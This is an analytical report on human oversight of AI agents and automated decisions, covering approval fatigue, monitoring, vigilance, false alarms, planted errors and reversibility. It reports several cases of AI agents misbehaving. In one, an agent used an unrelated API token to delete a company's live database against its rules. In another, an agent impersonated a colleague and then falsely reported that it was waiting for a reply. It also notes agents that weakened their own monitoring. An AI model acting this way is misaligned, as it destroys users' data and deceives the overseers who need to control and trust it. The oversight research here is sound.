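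Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference too small to rule out chance. An action can do harm that never appears in the code, for instance by deleting data or exposing a password. Of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The survey is self-reported and cannot show causation, but it gives little support to the idea that warnings alone will make reviewers more careful.

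Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". A Python program can do almost anything, so this one rule removes most of the protection.

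*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval request gave too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. Sterz and colleagues would say that the user has causal power but no epistemic access.

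### Does approving wear down the approver?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies design oversight of agents has a basic flaw, which is that "oversight degrades the overseer". According to the paper, users who want to finish a piece of work also have to judge whether each step is safe, while the agent produces plans, explanations and commands faster than anyone can read them. They therefore take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes.

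Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over time, the user practises the underlying task less and loses some of the skill needed to judge it. The user is then least prepared for the rare case that needs a person. Bainbridge had earlier made the same point about control rooms.

Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent, a problem Bainbridge did not have to consider. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training can lead the agent to produce more of them, making careful review even less likely. By Goodhart's law, approval would then become a less reliable measure of good work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises a related concern about systems that use past approvals to set future permissions. Such systems would treat repeated approval as evidence of trust, when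 it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention falls within a session. It does not show lasting harm, because the testers' alertness might have recovered by the next morning. For longer-term effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on early studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. They present the training loop as a possibility and report no actual case of it.

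They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often as part of a long plan. The distinction is fair, but there are signs of adaptation. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. These users seem to be replacing case review with supervision, which may be a sensible use of limited attention if they notice the right things.

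Another objection is that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated AI that reliable, and that training on people's preferences cannot produce it if those people prefer answers that discourage them from checking. This reply is convincing for current agents, whose developers still document dangerous actions. It would be less convincing if independent tests, rather than users' approvals, showed that an agent almost never took such actions.

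### Judging before seeing the advice

The recruiter's screen showed the AI's preference before she could form her own. A designer can reverse the order, so that the reviewer records a decision before seeing the advice. This is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, features that make people think about a case before they can accept an answer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment on them by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which had 199 participants. These features reduced overreliance on the AI more than adding explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it the most.

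That dislike matters because a company that chooses its design by user satisfaction will tend to drop the safeguard, and users who can switch it off may do so, as many have with permission requests. The reviewer also has to work through every case, which uses up much of the time automation was meant to save. The method therefore suits a decision to remove a child from a family better than a request to open a file. It does give the organization a record of how often the advice changed the reviewer's mind and whether the change was for the better.

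### Independent evidence

An explanation from the same system that gave the advice is not independent evidence. Lumbroso describes experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency in the answer.

A second opinion may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. In three of the cases, the advice contained a deliberate serious error. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light summarizing ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

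A gain of that size would be valuable in a hospital, but the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it does not show which helped. The method requires three extra ratings per case and fails when all the models make the same mistake, in which case a green light could make the physician more confident in a wrong answer.

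For coding agents, useful evidence can be as simple as a list of what will change. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected lists of code changes were less likely to approve four types of risky action, including destructive commands, though this may be because careful people are more likely to inspect the lists. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a permission request could also show whether the user will be able to undo the action, which would help people focus on the requests that matter.

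### Fewer but weightier approvals

Claude Code users refuse only 3% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People evidently engage more with plans. Some of those rejections will be about taste or direction rather than danger, so the 39% does not measure how many errors people catch. Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

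The choices given to the reviewer matter too. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) call it "trivial monitoring" when a person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. They think such arrangements are especially prone to automation bias and fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some tools now let the user edit an action before approving it, or comment on a plan.

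Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and replaced most human approvals with automatic ones. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agent Codex, in which 9,280 stayed inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person. A separate AI reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and a person had to deal with the other three.

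Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its experiment, or 89%. The human testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so on those figures, keeping a human reviewer behind the check would have added very little. However, the testers saw every request. Someone who sees three requests instead of 720 may review them much more carefully, and the experiment did not test that.

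The automatic checks also have weaknesses. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, an earlier version missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent which deliberately hides its purpose could make a harmful request look harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and accepts that the automatic check may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every command.

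### Protected time

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long reviews among several people, but they report no trial measuring how many more errors reviewers of AI agents catch as a result. Anthropic's figures suggest that even if a break fully restored a tester's attention, the tester would still refuse only about 17% of dangerous commands, the rate early in a session. Rest can slow the decline, but it cannot make up for a request that is hard to understand or that people expect to be safe.

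More time per case would probably help the office reviewer in the earlier example, who had 420 minutes for 475 minutes of work. Her employer could give her 88 cases a day instead of 100, which would take about 418 minutes at the same rate of errors. The employer would then need roughly 14% more reviewers for the same number of cases. To find out how much the extra time helps, the employer could plant a few known errors among the cases and count how many she catches, which is how Anthropic tested its reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break or retraining, but they warn that an employer can turn such tests into workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

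## Monitoring a system while it runs

An employer can plant errors to check how well one reviewer is doing. To assess the whole system, someone has to look at many decisions together and compare them with a baseline. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring this way, with a baseline that may be a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm.

### What to watch, and against what baseline

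Suppose a city uses software to decide who gets a discounted bus pass. Its staff could watch five things:

| What they watch | Baseline | Who gets the alert | What that person may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: applications with no income figure | The same month last year | Data team | Hold the applications and ask for the figure |
| Outputs: refusal rate in each district | Officials' refusal rate before automation | Service manager | Stop automatic refusals |
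| Overrides: how often officials reverse the software | The first three months of use | Designers | Change the rule or retrain the model |
| Complaints per 1,000 refusals | The city's other services | Complaints officer | Reopen similar cases |
| Outcomes: refused applicants who did qualify | A limit the city chose in advance | Outside auditor | Order corrections and refunds |

The last column matters as much as the first because if an alert goes to someone who can only forward it, part of the intervention window passes before anyone can act.

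The baseline can hide a problem too. If an alert goes off only when refusals rise by more than one percentage point from one month to the next, a rate that climbs half a point every month will rise six points in a year without triggering it. A fixed baseline would catch this in the third month, but it goes out of date when the applicants change, for example because a large factory closes. And if officials treated some applicants unfairly before automation, matching their refusal rate doesn't show that the system is fair.

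Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) includes a talk by Motahhare Eslami on users who investigate algorithms themselves and find harms that formal audits miss. But complaints come only from people who notice an error and have the energy to pursue it, and most people in the Robodebt pilots never made contact.

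Overall accuracy can look steady while errors rise sharply in a small group. Say 200 of 10,000 applicants are self-employed, and the software wrongly decides 2% of applications in every group. Then a new tax form raises its error rate for the self-employed to 30%. Mistakes in that group rise from 4 to 60, but the overall error rate rises only from 2% to 2.56%.

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, found a similar gap between tasks. One AI model got 92.7% of items right across six kinds of financial paperwork, but only 31.9% when it had to reconcile account balances. Breaking the figures down by group and by task reveals such gaps, but figures for small groups are noisy. With 200 self-employed applicants and a true error rate of 2%, for example, the number of mistakes would usually vary by chance between one and eight.

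### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer and report when it made a double step. They missed more of the double steps as time went on. Bainbridge concluded from his work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She argued that people therefore cannot monitor for unlikely faults, and that an automatic alarm with a sound has to do this instead.

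"Cannot" is a little strong, since Mackworth's subjects missed more signals as time went on, but not all of them. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still in dispute. People may become worse at distinguishing signals from the background or more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or their attention may lapse. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the share of signals people detect cannot distinguish reduced ability from reluctance. An employer could make people less reluctant by reducing the penalty for mistaken reports, but that would do little for someone whose attention has lapsed.

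Some remedies for the decline in vigilance work whatever its cause. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports Mackworth's finding that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are not tired. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets appear in 2% of images rather than 50%, people look at fewer objects in each image and detect a smaller share of the targets. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyse an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students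 missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, although they knew how common these were.

Asking more people does not necessarily help. If each of three people independently misses a share q of the cancerous cells, the majority misses

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

If each person's miss rate, q, is 30%, a majority vote misses only 21.6%. If q is 51.1%, the majority misses 51.6%, slightly more than one person alone. The students' votes followed this pattern, and larger groups missed more.

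Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners. They also list remedies that failed, such as making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at.

Better software can be harder to oversee because its errors are rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking very accurate output may therefore cost more. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

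People can also miss a system's gradual decline. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked with an AI whose reliability fell during the experiment. Afterwards, only six reported noticing, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Their average trust in the AI had fallen, so some may have reacted to the decline without recognizing it. Someone who sees one case at a time can't see the trend, which is a good reason to track reliability on a chart and set an alarm for when it drops.

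### Who notices when the alarm fails

Bainbridge pointed out that if an alarm monitors the system, the operator probably won't notice when the alarm stops working, because it has worked acceptably for so long. A traditional answer is to make operators keep a written log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary, which helps, but someone still has to notice if the outermost alarm fails.

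An organization installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, but then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer is faster and weighs more factors, the operator cannot verify each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The rule that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways solves part of the problem. An alarm that sounds only when there is trouble is silent both when all is well and when it is broken. If it also sends a signal every minute to confirm that it is running, a missing signal becomes a warning. This catches an alarm that has stopped working but not one that runs with the wrong threshold, so someone also has to test it occasionally with a known fault.

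Decision software that lacks an applicant's income should also stop and show that the figure is missing. Robodebt used an average instead, and the resulting debts looked the same as those calculated from actual income.

A system should also be unable to tamper with the alarm that monitors it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened their own monitoring.

### Why most alarms can be false

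Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and 100 of them are wrong. An alarm catches 90% of the wrong decisions and misfires on 5% of the correct ones:

true alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms: 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995

share of alarms that are real: 90 ÷ 5,085 ≈ 1.8%

The alarm is fairly accurate, but correct decisions outnumber wrong ones 999 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. At five minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 424 hours to find at most 90 errors. They would probably miss some, because errors would be about as rare among the alarms as targets were in the set of baggage images where 2% contained one.

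Even an alarm that caught all 100 errors would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2.0%. Cutting the misfire rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to about 15%, but an alarm with a stricter threshold usually misses more errors. An airport may reasonably accept thousands of false alarms to find one bomb, but a city probably would not accept that many to find one mistake in issuing bus passes.

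*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewer overload can go unnoticed long before any failure occurs. Reviewers with approval fatigue still answer requests, so the work appears to be going well.

### Auditing what nobody flagged

In the example, the alarm misses ten errors among 94,915 decisions that nobody has a reason to look at, or about one in every 9,500. An auditor who checks 1,000 of these decisions at random has only a 10% chance of finding any of the errors.

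Random audits of unflagged decisions are good at revealing a large blind spot in an alarm. If a new kind of error affects 1% of those decisions, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one such error. DWP mixes randomly chosen advance requests in with the flagged ones, and these can serve as the audit sample.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone. That number rose to 25 when jurisdictions also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, which would otherwise have been cleared without review.

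An auditor who reads the same file as the software will miss whatever the file leaves out, such as the broken lift in the nursing-care example.

### Planting known errors

Airports can measure detection directly with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that at many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats.

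Screeners might not catch 88% of real weapons, because they may be learning to spot flaws in the test images rather than weapons. When 51 screeners examined 600 of the images, they judged about a third to be unrealistic. Some planted objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. The problem is fixable, since it affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags.

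A hit rate can also be misleading because a screener who stops every bag scores 100%. An employer needs to count false alarms on ordinary bags as well.

Planted targets can improve detection as well as measure it, but the benefit is narrow. Becker and colleagues had students search for a rare T or O among similar letters. Detection of a letter improved when it also appeared in the planted trials. When every planted target was the same letter, detection of the other did not improve. If that carries over to office work, a bank that plants only forged payslips will make its reviewers better at spotting forged payslips but not stolen identities.

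Adding known positive cases to reduce misses may also increase false alarms. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. The app mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had got those right. When the share of cancerous cells among the known images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

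A different method kept the known images at 20%. People gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the researchers used the known images to correct each person's estimates and then the group average. Groups of nine missed about 9% of cancerous cells this way, compared with 28% when they answered yes or no. False alarms rose, but only to around 3%.

Bainbridge rejected the idea of artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep its operator attentive, arguing that the operator would stop trusting the computer. She cited a study in which people performed worse with a computer aid, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

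Planting wrong recommendations to test the people who review an AI's advice can make the AI seem less reliable than it is, because the planted errors appear to be the AI's own. If one recommendation in 1,000 is really wrong and the employer adds 20 wrong ones, the reviewer sees 21 errors instead of one and may start to override good advice. Airport tests largely avoid this problem, because a planted gun makes the bags seem more dangerous without making the scanner seem less reliable.

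Becker and colleagues think planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common. A reviewer who thinks errors are common may stay alert, but she could also come to distrust the AI. Telling her which errors were planted may help. In most of their experiments, a message after each planted trial revealed where the target was, and detection still rose. An employer could likewise reveal each planted error as soon as the reviewer has responded, publish the real error rate separately, and reduce the number of tests if reviewers begin to reject correct advice. This is worth trying, but the students in the experiments had no adviser to distrust, so the results do not settle Bainbridge's point. The employer must also ensure that a planted error never takes effect.

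### Checking outcomes and keeping records

Another check is to compare decisions with facts that did not come from the system. The city could look up refused bus-pass applicants in later tax records and count how many had qualified. This can catch errors that both the software and the reviewer missed. However, it is slow, and some outcomes can never be observed. For example, a bank cannot see whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

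With AI agents, evidence independent of the agent's own reports may be available immediately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Checking whether the code had arrived would have exposed the problem.

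Wang and colleagues then examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of all the runs but never fully repaired. Typically an agent changed its next step but kept the false belief behind the problem. They judged that an independent checker who read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures.

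That figure comes from an AI annotator's judgment, not from a test. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often such a checker would object to a run that was going well, and the alarm arithmetic makes this false-alarm rate decisive.

Monitoring depends on a record from which someone can reconstruct a decision. For a decision about a bus pass, the record would include the data as they stood that day, the version of the software, the threshold, the result, what the official saw, and what the official did and when. Versions are easy to leave out. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) record the versions of the AI system, its surroundings and the scoring method, so that others can reproduce and audit a result after any of these changes.

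Good records can correct a mistaken diagnosis. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, after which the surrounding program issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who originally labelled these runs had blamed a different agent in 21 cases. The logs contained the real cause, but logs help only if somebody reads them and asks the right question.

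### How much human review a system needs

Organizations often measure oversight by how much of it takes place. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the amount of code passing a human reviewer does not show how closely the reviewer looked, how many defects got through, or whether the review changed any verdict. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), based on interviews with users of AI agents, also concludes that frequent interaction is not in itself evidence of effective oversight. Some users deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, while others stopped checking without noticing.

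More useful measures include the share of errors that people detect, whether their overrides are correct, and long-term results, all of which Langer and colleagues suggest. Monitoring should also track the share of correct outputs that people wrongly reject and the cost of the review.

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, estimated this cost for 16 AI systems that audited medical records. A typical question was whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system output a confidence level, and cases below a chosen threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose the threshold using 375 cases and tested it on another 375.

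Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of audits and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

The difference came from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

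Comparing systems at a single target is rough, because some output only a few distinct levels of confidence and cannot be tuned finely. Two other systems had identical accuracy, and the one with the more informative confidence needed nearly twice as much review, but it had overshot the target by 11 points.

Ahuja found that people have to check all of a tool's output if it doesn't state its confidence, since they have no basis for choosing what to skip. When the tools had to cite sources and state their confidence, the share of output people had to check fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. But for summaries of long financial documents, the stated confidence was almost useless.

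Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a clinician would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, and no clinicians took part. The radiologists who saw wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment did far worse. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target with clinicians who were right 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 needed at least 80.5%. A hospital could plant cases with known answers to measure how often its own clinicians are right.

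## Making decisions reversible

Reviewers and alarms miss some errors, and the damage from those errors depends on whether anyone can still undo them. A city that wrongly refuses someone a bus pass can issue one a month later, but a surgeon who has amputated the wrong leg can do very little to correct the mistake.

### Four kinds of action

The database researcher Jim Gray drew a distinction of this sort for computers. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, separates changes that a system can reverse, such as an update to a database record, from "real" actions that nobody can undo, such as a cash machine paying out notes. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend a finer division for AI agents. They want designers to establish in advance whether the effects of each type of action are reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. The same four kinds cover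 automated decisions in general:

| Kind | Example | Remedy | What the remedy leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A deleted file | Restore a saved copy | Any changes since the last copy |
| Compensable | A wrongful debt | Cancel the debt and refund payments | The months when the person went short |
| Pausable | An outgoing email | Cancel it before the server sends it | Nothing, if someone notices in time |
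| Final | Amputation of the wrong leg | None | The whole injury |

A rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state, for example by restoring a file. A compensating action, such as a refund, is a new action that offsets an earlier one nobody can erase.

How reversible an action is depends on timing and preparation as well as on the action itself. Deleting a file is final if nobody kept a copy. The sender of an email can cancel it while it waits on the server, but can only send a correction afterwards. If the email revealed a patient's diagnosis, a correction cannot undo the disclosure. Many medical acts are less final than an amputation. A doctor can cancel a prescription before the pharmacist fills it, and may be able to give an antidote after the patient has taken the drug.

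### Going back within one system

The simplest tool for rollback is a *snapshot*, a copy of a system's data at one moment. To roll back, an operator stops the system, replaces its data with the snapshot and restarts it. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email system that took snapshots every ten minutes, hour, day and week, and gradually deleted the older ones. Its storage device could hold only 31 snapshots, which covered up to a month, with as many as 20 from the past day.

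Rolling back to a snapshot discards every later change, good or bad. If an operator takes three weeks to notice an error, restoring a snapshot from before the error also loses three weeks of good email. A snapshot also covers only the storage it was taken from, and it doesn't help if the same event destroys both the data and the snapshot.

*Delayed deletion* lets people recover files deleted by mistake. When someone deletes a file, the system hides it but erases it only after a set period, and until then anyone with the right permission can restore it. The delay has to apply to every way a person or program can delete the file. It is a problem when data must be erased immediately, for example because the file contains a leaked password.

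A *transaction* is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. To move £100 between two accounts at the same bank, the system starts a transaction, subtracts £100 from one account, adds £100 to the other and then *commits*, which makes both changes permanent. If the computer crashes between the two changes, the system uses a log of earlier values to put the £100 back.

Standard recovery methods prevent half-finished changes but can't undo a finished change that was a mistake. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes transactions that were correct by the system's rules when it committed them, but that people later found to be wrong for reasons outside the system. Most wrong benefit decisions are of this type, because the software worked exactly as designed.

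Correcting such a decision requires a compensating action. In Gray's example, an employer who has underpaid a worker makes a further payment for the difference. He compares this with bookkeeping, where an accountant who finds an error leaves the old entry alone and adds a new one to offset it. An auditor can then see the mistake, the correction and the date of each, a history that is lost when software overwrites the wrong figure.

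### Undoing a chain of actions

A transaction needs one system that controls all the changes, but someone who books a trip may need a flight, a hotel room and a car from three companies, each with its own database. Third Bit's *The Saga Pattern* uses this example to explain a *saga*, a sequence of separate transactions, each with a compensating action ready. If the program books the flight and the hotel but finds no car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

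Cancelling a booking does not always undo its effects. The hotel may charge the traveller a £30 cancellation fee. While the seat was booked, another customer may have seen the flight as full and bought a more expensive ticket. A cancellation can also fail, in which case the program has to keep trying or ask a person to deal with it.

Retrying a request can also duplicate an action. If the connection drops just after a program requests a refund, the program cannot determine whether the refund went through, and a second request might pay it twice. The usual protection is to give each request a unique key, so that the receiving system can detect a repeat and ignore it. Wang and colleagues point out that this works less well with AI agents, because the model generates the request again each time. The wording may change, so a key derived from it may not match the original.

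In some current frameworks, rolling an agent back to an earlier state can make it repeat a payment, because the rollback erases the agent's record of the payment without reversing the payment itself. A sensible precaution is to keep the list of completed payments outside the part of the system that operators roll back, and to check it before each new payment.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state also fails when the fault is in a plan or policy that the agent will follow again. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found this kind of fault in 56. In 35, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough.

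### Rewind, repair, replay

Recovery-oriented computing, a research programme of the early 2000s, tried to prevent both the loss of good data and the return of the original fault. According to Candea, Brown and colleagues (2004) in *Recovery-oriented computing*, the programme started from the idea that building systems to recover fast may be more productive than trying to build systems that never fail. Brown and Patterson applied this idea to email, partly because studies attributed roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operator mistakes.

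Suppose an operator installs a spam filter on Monday and discovers on Wednesday that it has been deleting genuine messages. Recovery then has three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The operator restores the whole system to a snapshot from before the filter was installed.
2. **Repair.** The operator corrects the filter.
3. **Replay.** The system repeats everything that users and senders have done since the snapshot, and this time the messages pass through the corrected filter.

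Replay depends on a program that sits in front of the email server and records what each person wanted to do, such as "delete this message". If it recorded the resulting changes to the disk instead, replaying them would bring back the damage.

Reversing a decision is difficult when people have already seen its results. If the corrected filter removes a message that a user has already read, the system puts a note in her mailbox explaining why. If she deleted a message after reading it and the replay changes its contents, the system can cancel the deletion and tell her, since she might have kept the new version.

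A recoverable system needs to delay some messages to and from the outside world. Normally, a sender gets a failure notice when an email cannot be delivered. Brown and Patterson's system immediately sent a provisional notice saying it would keep trying, and delayed the final notice, typically by four hours. If the operator fixed the fault within that time, the email still arrived, but late. After sending the final notice, the system would not deliver the email during a replay, because the sender might already have done something else, such as phoning the recipient.

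A benefits agency could use the same method after finding a faulty formula. It would correct the formula and recalculate every claim from the original wage reports, including the claims of people who never complained. The agency would then know what it should have paid, but it would still have to find the people it had underpaid and send them the money.

### Fast repair and rare failure

The usual argument for fast recovery uses a measure called availability, the share of time a system is working:

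availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures, counted here as running time only, and MTTR is the mean time to repair. Take a system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and needs 10 hours to repair:

1,000 / 1,010 ≈ 99.0%

Engineers can improve this by repairing it in one hour or by making failures ten times rarer:

1,000 / 1,001 ≈ 99.9%

10,000 / 10,010 ≈ 99.9%

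Either way, downtime falls from about 87 hours a year to about 9. Faster repair is often easier to demonstrate. A team can cause a fault on purpose and time the recovery in an afternoon, but one system would have to run for more than a year to show a single gap of 10,000 hours between failures.

Very high availability limits how much people can take part in running a system. The project page *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* gives the US public telephone system as the best case, at 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. It adds that no system can reach this level if people have to take part in every operational decision. People can still choose the recovery procedure beforehand, but software has to carry it out.

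But the formula is a poor guide to harm, because ten one-hour failures count the same as one ten-hour failure. That is reasonable for a website, but if each failure of a medical device injures a patient, the ten short failures injure ten patients instead of one.

It also ignores wrong decisions that a system makes while it is running normally. Gray called a system *unavailable* if it does not do the right thing in time, and *unreliable* if it does the wrong thing without detecting the error. Robodebt's website could have been available 99.9% of the time while it produced false debts. If a period of wrong decisions counts as a failure, the repair time has to include the time before anyone notices. A fault that takes 99 hours to notice and one hour to fix gives

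1,000 / 1,100 ≈ 90.9%

and fixing it in six minutes instead of an hour would raise this by less than 0.1 percentage points. Better monitoring would help far more.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. According to the AI Incident Database, an AI agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

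The founder described the incident in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent had been doing a routine job in *staging*, a separate environment for testing. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete live data. The agent sent a single request, Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the volume was gone nine seconds later.

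The deletion also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Crane quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy he could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies, his customers, reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

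Railway did have another copy. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at a different site. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could restore the data, and his customers had got through Saturday without their bookings. Railway's chief executive contacted Crane on the Sunday, and the data were back within 30 minutes (Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*), apparently complete (Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*).

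Several safeguards could have changed the outcome, but the written instructions already in place failed. PocketOS's setup told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, and the agent later listed the rules it had broken.

A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, because Railway's system would have refused the request. Crane complains that Railway offered no such tokens. Abdelwahab replies that it did, including tokens limited to one project or environment, but accepts that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Even a good permission system only limits which actions a program may take, so a program allowed to delete test volumes can still delete the wrong one.

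Crane also wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. People approve most routine requests without much thought, but a request to delete the live database would have been rare and alarming, and someone who had asked for a small job in the test environment would probably have refused it.

Delayed deletion is the safeguard that best fits this case, and Railway already had it. Customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have been long enough. Unlike a narrow token, the delay would have worked even if nobody had foreseen where the agent might find a password, provided the same token could not cancel the delay. The rental companies would still have lost service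 until someone reversed the deletion.

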